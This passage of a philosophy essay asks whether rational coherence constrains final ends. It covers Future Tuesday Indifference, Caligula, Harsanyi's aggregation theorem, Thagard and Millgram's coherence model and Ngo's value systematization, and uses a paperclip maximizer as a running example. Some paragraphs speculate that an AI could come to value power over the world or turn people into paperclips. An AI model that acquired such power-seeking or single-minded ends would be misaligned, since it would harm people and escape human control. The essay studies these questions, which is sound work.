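Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory has no rules for how to describe a decision. It assumes that the description already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice cannot claim that the list of three outcomes and the list of four both include everything he cares about, and once he settles on one of them, the axioms apply to it as usual.

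Mamou illustrates the assumption with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the choice is between 400 people dying and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble. Critics who call these answers inconsistent assume that subjects care only about the number of deaths and see "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same result.

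Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to remove the need for any such assumption, because it guarantees that coarse and fine descriptions agree. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, the desirability of staying at home is a weighted average:

Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C given H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C given H)

Suppose that home without cowardice has desirability 10, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and home with cowardice 0. If Maurice thinks staying at home has an even chance of being cowardly, home is worth 5, between Rome and mountaineering. But if the alternative is mountaineering, he is sure that staying at home would look cowardly, so home is worth 0. If the alternative is Rome, home is worth 10. He still chooses in a circle, and the formula does not determine whether he may value the two ways of staying at home differently. Mamou agrees that Jeffrey's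 theory leaves Maurice's rationality unsettled.

Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to represent decisions and concedes that an argument against Humeans might succeed there. Such a theory must either count everything Herb finds relevant as relevant or exclude some of his concerns. Excluding any of them requires a claim that goes beyond consistency.

A Humean could instead accept that the axioms mainly serve interpretation. Filipović distinguishes theories of ideal rationality from explanatory uses of decision theory, in which we charitably assume that people maximize expected utility and explain their actions on that basis. Maurice's apparent cycle gives an interpreter a useful clue that he cares about courage. But an interpreter who is willing to posit any concern can posit one for Herb too, and so could never use transitivity to criticise him.

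Filipović would rather keep the original descriptions and give up the claim that transitivity binds every agent in every situation. Transitivity might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This avoids arguments about whether Maurice has three outcomes or four. However, it seems to require a judgement about which decisions may legitimately depend on the alternatives, which is very close to the judgement about justifiers that Broome wanted.

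### Trivial differences and paperclips

Even if Broome is right that transitivity needs a substantive standard, his argument does not determine which one. A modest standard would be enough to stop transitivity from being empty. One such standard might be that an outcome does not become different merely because the agent could have had one alternative and not another. This would count against Herb but still let Maurice appeal to cowardice. The paperclip maximizer would satisfy this standard, since it values a million paperclips equally whatever it turned down to get them.

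A more demanding standard could count the paperclip maximizer as irrational. If an extra paperclip never makes the world better, and only differences in goodness are justifiers, then rationality requires indifference between worlds that differ only in their number of paperclips, and the maximizer is not indifferent. But a critic would have to defend separately the premise that extra paperclips never make the world better, because the need to rule out Herb's excuses does not support it.

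Requirements of indifference also do not tell an agent which of two significantly different outcomes to prefer. A world of flourishing people and a world of nothing but paperclips differ in ways that make it rational to have a preference between them, so Broome's principle counts them as different outcomes and does not require indifference. A machine that prefers the paperclips complies with both of his proposals in that choice. To condemn its preference, a critic would need a further principle that requires it to prefer the people.

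## Arbitrary but consistent preferences

Some preferences seem as bizarre as Herb's but are not circular, and they are consistent without redescribing the outcomes. The best-known example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A man cares equally about his pleasures and pains in every part of his future, except that he does not care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Philosophers call his attitude Future Tuesday Indifference.

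Parfit considers this irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains, and the fact that it would come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He is charging a single preference with substantive irrationality, which Humeans cannot accept. One Humean reply is that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the Humean has already decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction about what people would want, it may be false, and even a correct prediction would not show whether the preference is irrational.

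### Changing his mind at midnight

In Parfit's description, the man cares about his pain in the normal way throughout each Tuesday. His preferences therefore change when Tuesday comes. Suppose that on day s he tries to minimize

Σ w(s, t) p(t),

where p(t) is the pain he will feel on day t, and w(s, t) is the weight he gives it when deciding on day s. The weight is 0 if t is a Tuesday later than s, and 1 otherwise. Say the operation would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 2 on Wednesday. On Monday he counts these as 0 and 2, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he counts them as 10 and 2, and wants to postpone. He might pay the surgeon on Monday to refuse any postponement, and then offer her more on Tuesday to allow one.

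His earlier and later selves conflict here, but caring less about some future pains need not cause such a conflict. If w(s, t) = d^(t − s) for some d between 0 and 1, each day's pain counts d times as much as the previous day's. The relative weight of any two future days is then the same whenever he decides, so he never reverses his choice merely because time has passed.

Another of Parfit's characters also changes his mind. He cares equally about pain throughout the next twelve months and half as much about pain after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Two months later, both ordeals fall within the next twelve months, and he prefers the shorter one.

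The change of mind is probably not what makes Future Tuesday Indifference seem crazy. The man could end the conflict by starting to care about future Tuesdays, or by ceasing to care about his pain when Tuesday comes. The second change would make his preferences the same every day of the week, and he would no longer try to escape the agony he had arranged. Consistency over time does not favour the first change over the second.

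Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home, and very little about anyone farther away. He gives generously after a fire within the mile but gives nothing after a fire a quarter of a mile beyond it. He really does care less about the people beyond the line, and isn't just using it to limit his donations. His preferences need not change as long as he stays in the same house, yet Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational too.

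### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the charge of irrationality is much less convincing once we fill in the details of the case. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she fills them in. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, almost as though a different agent took over his body each Tuesday. The earlier agent arranges for the Tuesday agent to suffer, and the Tuesday agent tries to undo the plan. We may then be reacting to what looks like one agent mistreating another.

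Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. He goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. He remains calm during the operation and does not regret choosing it. Street argues that when we imagine Indy vividly, he is not so obviously irrational.

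Chappell replies that Indy is not a case of Future Tuesday Indifference. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Because he experiences pain differently on that day, he may just have the ordinary preference to be in pain when it will not make him suffer.

Chappell therefore proposes a man whose psychology is the same every day, and whose preferences refer to Tuesday itself. If he wrongly believed it was Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday would feel as terrible to him as any other pain. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday if necessary, or suffer moderately on Wednesday. The man chooses Tuesday. Inside the machine he may want the pain to stop, but only because he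 is mistaken about the date. His plan does not depend on a change in what he ultimately cares about.

The same choice creates a dilemma for Street. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it does not identify an inconsistency in the man who chooses Tuesday. Chappell concludes that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference still seems irrational, and a Humean can answer that it seems very strange but not irrational. If the man's reasons depend on what he wants, and he has never wanted to avoid pain on Tuesdays as such, his choice does not go against any of his reasons. To show that it does, Chappell needs Parfit's claim that suffering gives the man a reason to avoid it on any day.

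An agent that is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays could still be highly capable. A programmer could write a scheduling system that minimizes patients' pain but doesn't count pain on Tuesdays. The system could predict pain accurately, plan months ahead and move every painful operation to a Tuesday.

### Simplicity as a standard for ends

Making an exception for Tuesdays may itself be a kind of incoherence. Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, and would distrust a law of gravity that made an exception for Tuesdays. A similar standard for final ends would count against the man's preferences even though they are consistent.

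In *Examples of Irrational Desires*, Chappell (2007) argues that the man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike, so a more coherent set of desires would include concern for Tuesdays. He extends the argument to an amoralist who values himself and his friends for their own sake but cares about nobody else. A general desire for human well-being would help to explain and justify these narrower concerns, making the amoralist's desires more unified. On this view, pressure towards coherence gives even the amoralist a reason to care about morality.

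Michael Smith gave unity a similar role in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a desire for something for its own sake is open to criticism if it is not suitably general, or not part of a maximally coherent and unified set. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects that rational deliberation need not involve making one's desires systematically justifiable.

The comparison with science has a weakness. A simpler theory is preferable only if it fits the evidence about as well as its rivals, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for a final end. If the evidence is what the man actually wants, then it includes his indifference to Tuesdays, and a general concern for his future fits it worse. A scientist may dismiss one odd measurement as an error because she thinks the instrument failed to record a true value. To dismiss the man's indifference in the same way, we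 would have to think his desires can fail to match what is worth wanting.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a desire is correct when its object is desirable, much as a belief is correct when it is true. On this view, simplicity could help us judge which claims about desirability are true. But the man's fault would then be that he wanted the wrong things, which is not a structural fault.

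The demand for generality also needs a stopping point. A commenter on Chappell's post argues that if the man must extend his concern from six days to seven, he should also extend it to other people, then to all organisms, then to every emotion, and eventually to every property of every object. The simplest preference would be complete indifference between outcomes. In science, evidence rules out theories that are too simple, but consistency alone does not rule out indifference to everything. Chappell replies that it depends on which distinctions have genuine normative significance, and he thinks the one between happiness and misery does while the one between Tuesday and Wednesday doesn't. This is reasonable, but it means he can no longer show that the man is irrational from the form of his preferences alone.

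### Whether "arbitrary" has a neutral definition

Parfit says that his clearest cases involve a property that is "purely positional", such as being on a Tuesday or more than a mile away, and that draws an arbitrary line. This description does not define arbitrariness, because it uses the word "arbitrary". The word "positional" is more informative, but Parfit does not treat every preference based on position as irrational. He thinks it is not irrational to care more about members of one's own community, and he calls it perhaps defensible to care less about pain because it is further in the future.

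One could try to define arbitrariness through symmetry, so that a preference is arbitrary if it changes when we swap days and keep everything else the same. By this definition, the Tuesday man's preference is arbitrary, because exchanging his Tuesdays and Wednesdays changes what he prefers. But so is a preference for a life that starts badly and ends well over one with the same days in reverse order. A similar rule for people would make it arbitrary for a mother to care more about her own child than about a stranger's.

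If we instead require preferences to stay the same under every swap of outcomes, the agent must be indifferent between all outcomes. Take any two outcomes a and b, and let s be the permutation that exchanges them. The requirement implies that u(s(o)) = u(o) for every outcome o, so u(b) = u(s(a)) = u(a). Anyone who wants a weaker requirement has to choose which swaps should make no difference, and therefore judge which differences between outcomes matter.

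If we measure simplicity by length of description, how simple a preference seems depends on the language used to describe it, much as in Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". Let "offpain" mean pain on any day except Tuesday. The Tuesday man's preference then sounds simpler than an ordinary person's, because he wants to minimize offpain, while an ordinary person wants to minimize both offpain and pain on Tuesdays. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths differ by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. But the constant may be much larger than the few symbols needed to make an exception for Tuesdays.

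One can fairly answer that "offpain" is an unnatural word and that we should use the vocabulary that best describes the world. In that vocabulary, the Tuesday man's end may be more complicated than ordinary prudence. But a program that counts paperclips is presumably much shorter than one that weighs friendship, justice, pleasure and knowledge. If simplicity made final ends more rational, the paperclip maximizer's end might therefore be more rational than most human ends.

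Smith now accepts that even general, coherent and unified desires can be arbitrary in another sense. They can be idiosyncratic, because people with such desires can still want very different things. In 1994 he tried to exclude idiosyncratic desires by requiring that all possible agents whose desires were immune to criticism would converge on the same ones. Agreement among actual people would not have been enough, because even if they all happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, this would still be a contingent fact about them.

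Smith now thinks his argument that ideal reasoners would converge in their desires failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and reject them on grounds they find satisfactory. One ends up with utilitarian desires and the other with contractualist ones. We could say that either reasoned from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, but the convergence of ideal reasoners was meant to establish that. He has since tried to derive moral requirements from the nature of agency instead.

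Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the daleks*, had already denied that holding moral commitments presupposes expecting that rational agents must converge on them. On his view, people can take morality seriously even if their justification for it is internal to their own outlook.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims at other people's suffering for its own sake. This Caligula has no false beliefs about his victims, plans well and has no conflicting desires. Unlike the Tuesday man, he does not have to make an exception for any particular day or place.

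Caligula is a problem for constructivists, who hold that truths about an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own evaluative standpoint. Street is a Humean constructivist. According to Walden, she denies that any substantive moral conclusions follow merely from taking up the standpoint of someone who makes normative judgments. On her view, an agent's reasons depend on the particular values it happens to have, which seems to imply that Caligula has reason to torture people.

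Those who accept a value-based theory of reasons take this as an objection. They think that a victim's agony gives Caligula a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants, and that he can be coherent and still fail to respond to that reason. Kantians such as Korsgaard reject the example because they think practical reasoning itself commits every agent to moral requirements.

Street can accept the implication and explain why it sounds so bad. According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), she suggests setting aside our intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from reasons overall. We are right to call Caligula cruel, and perhaps to say that he has no moral reason to torture anyone, but this does not show that he is mistaken about what he has most reason to do. Parfit himself similarly says that having no concern for others is deplorable but perhaps not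 irrational.

This explanation does not apply to the Tuesday man, whose choices need not harm anyone but himself. If his choice of agony still seems mistaken, we cannot easily attribute that to moral disapproval. Street has to rely on her claim that the case seems less irrational when we imagine it in detail, and Chappell's version makes that claim harder to believe. But the intuition that the Tuesday man is irrational may come from his peculiar exception, so we may learn little from it about Caligula.

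A standard of simplicity or generality does not rule out Caligula's preferences. Suppose a benefactor wants to maximize W, the total well-being of everyone, including herself, while a Caligula wants to maximize −W, so that he welcomes suffering in anyone, including himself. Their goals differ in form only by a minus sign. He prefers one prospect to another exactly when she has the opposite preference. His preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory if hers do, and they treat people, times and places just as impartially.

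A Caligula who includes himself in the suffering he wants has more general preferences than one who excludes himself. If Gibbard's Caligula dropped that exception, he would treat like cases more alike and would want even more suffering.

### Paperclips on every day of the week

The paperclip maximizer values every paperclip equally, regardless of when or where it exists, who made it or who owns it. A ban on distinctions between times, places or people therefore gives the maximizer no reason to change its end. A machine that ignored paperclips made on Tuesdays would violate the ban, but it could comply by starting to value those paperclips too.

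Chappell's argument against the amoralist does not work against the maximizer either. We can ask the amoralist why other people do not matter too because he already values some people for their own sake, but the maximizer values nobody that way. We could ask it why it values paperclips and not staples, but that might only lead it to a more general end, such as maximizing metal fasteners or manufactured objects of every kind. To come to care about people, it would need some reason to think that they matter in a way that staples do not.

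A critic can still say that caring about paperclips for their own sake is arbitrary because nothing about them deserves it. Parfit holds that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, which would support this charge, but he applies the principle generously. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who, for no reason at all, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this desire "an excellent whim" rather than irrational. He thinks an apparently crazy desire can escape criticism if, for example, its object is aesthetically appealing.

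Parfit also thinks that people cannot be irrational merely for liking or disliking a sensation, such as the feel of a cold shower. Chappell similarly distinguishes tastes from preferences. Someone who enjoys chocolate has a good reason to choose it, though he needs no reason to enjoy it. The maximizer cannot defend its end this way, because it wants paperclips to exist even where it will never perceive them, and it need not enjoy them. To defend the end as more than a whim, it would have to identify something good about the existence of paperclips. A critic of the end would have to argue that there is nothing good about their existence, or not enough to justify what the machine gives up to make them.

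## Conflicts among several final ends

The paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips for their own sake, so nothing else it wants can count against making them. People usually have many final ends, and these often conflict. Someone may want both to get a lot of research done and to spend relaxed evenings with friends. She can trade these ends off against each other, reinterpret them so that they fit together, or give one up. Each response might make her more coherent, so coherence may be able to change the ends of an agent that has several.

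### Adding ends together

Suppose a machine has two final ends: that there be paperclips and that there be forests. Let the utility functions u₁ and u₂ measure how well an outcome serves each end, and let U represent the machine's overall preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society's preferences relate to those of its members. The theorem also applies to a single agent and its ends.

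The theorem assumes that the machine's overall preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, as do the preferences it would have if it cared about only one of its ends. It also assumes that the overall preferences follow the ends wherever they agree. If two prospects serve both ends equally well, the machine is indifferent between them. If one prospect serves some end better and neither end worse, the machine prefers it. It follows that

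U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂ and some constant c. The proof has four steps:

1. Give each prospect a pair of expected utilities, one for paperclips and one for forests. The machine is indifferent between prospects with the same pair, so its overall expected utility depends only on the pair.
2. A gamble with even chances of two prospects has a pair halfway between theirs, and an overall expected utility halfway between theirs. The same holds in proportion for other probabilities.
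3. Overall utility therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two pairs. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves in this way.
4. If some prospects differ only in how well they serve paperclips, the machine prefers those that serve them better, so w₁ is positive. The same reasoning applies to forests and w₂.

Say the machine has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) for paperclips and forests.

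| Option | Utility with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Utility with weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only paperclips (10, 0) | 5 | 8 |
| Only forests (0, 10) | 5 | 2 |
| Some of each (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights the compromise is best, but with a weight of 0.8 on paperclips and 0.2 on forests, the machine should make only paperclips. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise is best whenever the weight on paperclips is between 0.4 and 0.6. The machine satisfies the axioms with any of these weights, so coherence does not determine which weights it should have. The weights also mean little without the scales used to score each end. If we halve every forest score and double the weight on forests, the machine makes the same choices.

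The theorem does exclude some preferences. Suppose a fourth option scores (4, 4). It can't be best under any weights, because one of the two extremes always has a utility of at least 5. If the machine preferred (4, 4) to each extreme, independence would require it to prefer (4, 4) to a coin toss between them. But the coin toss has expected scores of (5, 5), which is better for both ends. One could defend this preference by supposing that the machine also values balance, since the coin toss is certain to leave it with either no paperclips or no forests. But balance would then be a third end, which the scores omit.

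An agent keeps an end even when another end outweighs it. With a weight of 0.8 on paperclips and 0.2 on forests, the machine gives up the forests to make paperclips, but it would still save a forest if it could make just as many paperclips.

### Making vague ends more specific

Many ends are too vague to score. For example, a scholar who wants to do good research and be a good parent may not yet know what either would involve. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson describes how someone can reason from a vague end to a more definite one. He distinguishes this from deducing what a rule implies and from looking for a means to an end.

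Suppose the scholar decides that being a good parent means, for her, being at home every evening. She has not deduced this, since plenty of good parents work at night. Being at home is now part of what being a good parent consists in for her, rather than a means to it in the way that a train ticket is a means to reaching Rome. She has reasoned from one end to a more specific one, which she can also want for its own sake. This answers the old objection that nobody can deliberate about ends because deliberation starts from them.

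She still needs a way to choose among the possible specifications. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which develops the idea from Aristotle, recommends the one that makes all of a person's ends fit together best, and adds that a trained perception of her situation helps her notice what those ends are. If the scholar also decides that good research means one careful book every ten years, she may be able to pursue both ends without sacrificing either. The machine could similarly come to want old forests and paperclips made from recycled steel.

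But fit among ends is too easy to achieve. The scholar could decide that being a good parent means never missing a birthday, leaving her free to work on all the other days of the year. This looks more like abandoning the end than specifying it. To judge that, we have to know something about what children need, which we cannot learn from the fit among her ends. A person with well-trained perception might see it, but she would then be responding to reasons and not merely making her ends agree.

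The dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) argues that a coherence theory needs some element of stability, because the most coherent set of goals can change radically when circumstances change a little. Without that stability, someone who always adopted the most coherent set might redefine parenthood whenever her teaching timetable changed.

### Rejecting an end that does not fit

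A more radical proposal allows an agent to reject a final end because it fits badly with everything else. In *Inference to the Best Plan*, Thagard and Millgram (1995) offer this proposal as a more realistic account of human decisions than standard decision theory. On their theory of deliberative coherence, actions and goals cohere when one helps bring about the other, and conflict when they are hard to combine. Some goals also have a priority of their own, which may come from biological needs or upbringing. An agent decides by finding the most coherent set of actions and goals.

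Their program, DECO, represents each action and goal by a unit whose activation ranges from −1 to 1. Positive links join units that cohere, and negative links join units that conflict. One unit is always active and has positive links to the goals that have their own priority. All the other units start at 0, and the program updates them together until their values settle, usually in fewer than 100 rounds. The agent accepts an action or goal if its final value is above 0 and rejects it if the value is below 0.

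Thagard and Millgram apply the program to Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard. Three of his goals have their own priority: scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own. Moving would contribute to his prestige, salary, excitement and intellectual environment, while staying would make him and his family more comfortable. His comfort also conflicts weakly with excitement. The program accepts moving and rejects staying, and his own comfort is much less favoured than his other goals. But if the two comfort goals also have their own priority from the start, the program recommends staying.

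A smaller example shows how this works without running the program. *Coherence*, a textbook chapter, presents a later model by Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt, which treats coherence as satisfying constraints. A positive link is satisfied if the agent accepts both items or rejects both, and a negative link if the agent accepts exactly one. We add up the weights of the satisfied links and, to represent priority, add a number for each final end the agent accepts.

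Suppose the machine's paperclip end has priority 0.8 and its forest end has priority 0.5. It can mine some wooded hills to help make paperclips or protect them to preserve the forest, but not both. The network therefore has a positive link between each action and the end it serves, and a negative link between the two actions. All three links have weight 1.

| What the machine accepts | Satisfied links | Priority | Total |
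|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and paperclips | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Protection and forests | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Mining, paperclips and forests | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

No other combination scores above 3.5, so the machine should mine the hills and reject its forest end. If it kept that end while mining, it would gain 0.5 for the end's priority but lose 1 for accepting the end while rejecting the action that preserves the forests.

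Now suppose the machine also wants birdsong for its own sake, with priority 0.5, and that forests contribute to birdsong, which adds a fourth link. Mining and paperclips now score 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, while protection, forests and birdsong score 4 + 1 = 5. Accepting all three ends would break at least one link, so it could score at most 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. The machine should therefore protect the hills and reject its paperclip end. That end's priority is unchanged and still higher than either of the others', but the machine started with a different set of ends.

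The machine probably has no good reason to reject an end merely because another end outweighed it in this choice. Next year it might be able to save a forest without making fewer paperclips. It would do so if it had only given its end of saving forests less weight, but it would have no motive to if it had rejected that end. Someone who stops wanting what she can't have may be less frustrated, but she hasn't learned that it wasn't worth wanting. Thagard and Millgram compare final ends to scientific evidence, which has considerable standing of its own, though scientists sometimes reject it. This comparison, like Chappell's between desires and theories, works only if an end can be mistaken.

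Coherence can also favour adding ends. Thagard and Millgram describe an academic torn between teaching and research, who decides to write a book based on a course she often teaches. The book contributes to both goals. They also mention someone who runs every day and then adopts the goal of running a marathon, choosing the end to suit the means. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, consider what this theory implies for instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning only finds means to ends a person already has. The runner is a plausible counterexample, although an instrumentalist could reply that he already wanted a purpose for his running. The program doesn't explain where new goals come from.

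### Broad values that absorb narrow ones

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes another way an agent with many ends might lose some of them. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example is someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions, decides that most of them concern welfare, and becomes a utilitarian. She used to value honesty for its own sake, but now she values it only as a means to welfare and lies whenever lying is useful.

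Ngo thinks that systematization balances simplicity against conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values. The balance can differ by subject. For example, people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food. An AI system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Once most of an agent's values have merged, a value left out may seem disproportionately complicated, and the agent may lose it.

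This is a prediction about how minds might develop, which Ngo admits is very speculative, not an argument that rationality requires them to develop this way. A commenter on his post doubts that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would start to care instead about a simpler value W that would generate all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut in planning, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. It would also have a motive to protect its present ends from change.

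Ngo replies that narrow values are often ill-defined. Someone with several moral rules may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, or even to say what a rule covers, such as what counts as lying. A broader value can settle such questions. The commenter answers that the agent could add its values together, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and choose whatever has the highest total. But the sum requires definite numbers, which ordinary moral rules may not provide. Ngo points out that people approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley and condemn pushing someone onto the tracks, while also holding that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference.

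Ngo seems right that vague values give an agent some reason to revise them, but it does not follow that the agent should adopt a broader value. Another commenter suggests that the agent could make an exception for each conflict, so that one rule takes priority in one situation and another rule elsewhere. Chess players tend to add exceptions like this to their rules as they improve. A long list of exceptions is less simple than utilitarianism, but it can be just as consistent.

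The commenter who proposed adding values together also describes how an agent could lose one. A psychopath wants money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill would never outweigh what he would lose by killing, so he conditions himself out of the urge to save himself from having to consider it. This removes a terrible desire, but the same reasoning would remove a slight wish to help strangers if helping them always meant giving up too much.

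Ngo doubts that systematization could go so far that an AI cared only about something like paperclips, partly because the system's earlier values would make such an end seem alien and undesirable. He also thinks power and human flourishing may be fairly simple values for a mind that already uses those concepts.

### Reasonable ambivalence

An agent may not need to resolve its conflicts. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, define ambivalence as wanting something, also wanting its opposite, and judging neither to be better. A recovering addict who still wants drugs but judges it best not to take them is not ambivalent in this sense. In their main example, a woman deciding whether to have a child wants to raise a family, but she also wants her freedom and worries about the life her child would have, and she can't decide which choice would be better.

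Feldman and Hazlett argue that it is fitting to want something if and only if it is good in some respect. Having a child would be good in some respects, and not having one would be good in others, so it is fitting for her to want both. If she wanted only one, she would be insensitive to what is good about the other. Beliefs are different, because a claim and its negation can't both be true.

They also defend her failure to decide which option is better. This can be reasonable if the options seem equally good, if their values seem impossible to compare, or if the situation is too complicated for her to tell. It can also be reasonable if the choice would change the values she would use to judge it, as having a child might. She still has to act, and might toss a coin, but she can remain ambivalent afterward.

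Frank Jackson argues that some apparent conflicts of desire are only rankings. For example, a teacher would enjoy wine with dinner but can't drink it and also mark exercises afterwards. He prefers marking to drinking, and drinking to doing neither, so his preferences do not conflict. Feldman and Hazlett accept that this might describe someone who has made up his mind, but they reply that an ambivalent person has no such ranking and so violates completeness.

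The machine with two ends could be ambivalent in this way. Suppose it prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher for every weight on paperclips between 0.3 and 0.7. It then has no preference among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), although it still prefers (6, 6) to (4, 4). If Thornley is right about incomplete preferences, it can also avoid a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

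The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that ambivalence, though sometimes reasonable, is never desirable for its own sake. He contrasted it with wholeheartedness, which requires a person to be clear about which side of a conflict she is on. Feldman and Hazlett answer that taking sides may only make the other desire feel alien. If the woman dismisses her wish for a child as something her parents imposed on her, she may still feel it, and if she does get rid of it, she may betray something she values.

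Their argument is persuasive in her case because both of her desires are for something good. They think we can criticize a sadist for wanting what is not good, so the argument could not be used to defend someone torn between kindness and cruelty. But it does show why a conflict between two ends need not be a reason to give up either.

### Practices instead of goals

A more sweeping objection is that rational people do not have goals of the kind these theories assume. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in *The Gradient*, argues that rational people instead take part in practices such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice includes actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, all of which help sustain and develop it. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing good mathematics, not by bribery or fraud. Grietzer's formula for this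 is "promote x x-ingly".

The formula works only if doing something well tends to lead to more of it being done well. Grietzer relies on the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that mathematics good in one way tends to produce mathematics good in other ways. In ordinary circumstances, then, a mathematician who does excellent work also does about as much for future mathematics as any mathematical work could. Grietzer allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire promising a hundred billion dollars for mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

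On this view, a value that promotes another can still be a final end. Suppose that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would take this as evidence that freedom matters only for those effects, and Ngo's utilitarian could stop treating it as an end for that reason. Grietzer takes it as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for its own sake, because its connections with other goods show that it belongs to a flourishing whole.

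Grietzer extends the formula to virtues such as kindness, and proposes a decision rule that adds two utilities. The first is how kind an action is, and the second, which has a lower maximum, is how much kindness the agent can expect to show in future. Suppose the action itself can earn up to 10 points and future kindness up to 3. The agent would choose an action worth 8 over one worth 9 if it added 2 points of future kindness. But it would never choose an action worth 2 over one worth 9, since future kindness can add at most 3 points.

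This is still a utility function, but it values how an agent acts as well as what results. Grietzer concedes that expected-utility theory can describe such agents, but thinks the functions it needs look unnatural. The view is therefore better understood as an alternative account of what people value and how they deliberate than as a rejection of the axioms. It does not show that a pure maximizer would be incoherent or impossible, and Grietzer grants that pure maximizers may well be a natural type of agent. It is also unclear where a practice ends. An AI mathematician might count acquiring computing power as part of doing mathematics, and Grietzer says there are good prospects for excluding this, but that doing so is not simple.

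### When there is only one end

None of these ways of resolving conflict gives the paperclip maximizer a reason to change its end. When an agent has only one end, Harsanyi's weighted sum reduces to w₁u₁ + c, which ranks every prospect exactly as u₁ does. The machine might have to specify whether a clip too small to hold paper counts as a paperclip, but it has no other final end that the answer must fit. It may be unsure which factory would produce more clips, but that is uncertainty about means, not ambivalence about paperclips. It also doesn't have several values to merge into a broader one.

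If paperclips are the only end with its own priority in the coherence network, the best combination of actions and goals always accepts them, however many other actions and goals the network contains. Any combination that rejects paperclips can be improved by reversing every acceptance and rejection. Two items that were both accepted are now both rejected, and vice versa, so every satisfied positive link remains satisfied. If exactly one of two items was accepted, exactly one still is, so every satisfied negative link remains satisfied too. The new combination therefore scores as much on links as the old one, and 0.8 more overall because it accepts paperclips.

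The machine's builders would have to give it at least one more final end before coherence could constrain its final ends. Even then, the machine might resolve a conflict between them in favour of paperclips, as it did when its forest end had a priority of only 0.5.

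## Attempts to derive limits on ends from coherence alone

Kantian philosophers argue that an agent cannot pursue any end, however trivial, without being committed to the value of whoever pursues it. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer that turns people into paperclips is incoherent, even though it has only one final end and so seems to have nothing for that end to conflict with.

### Whether means require ends worth having

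Nearly everyone accepts the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends, and many philosophers suspect that practical reason requires nothing more. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that nobody has to take the means to an end unless there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

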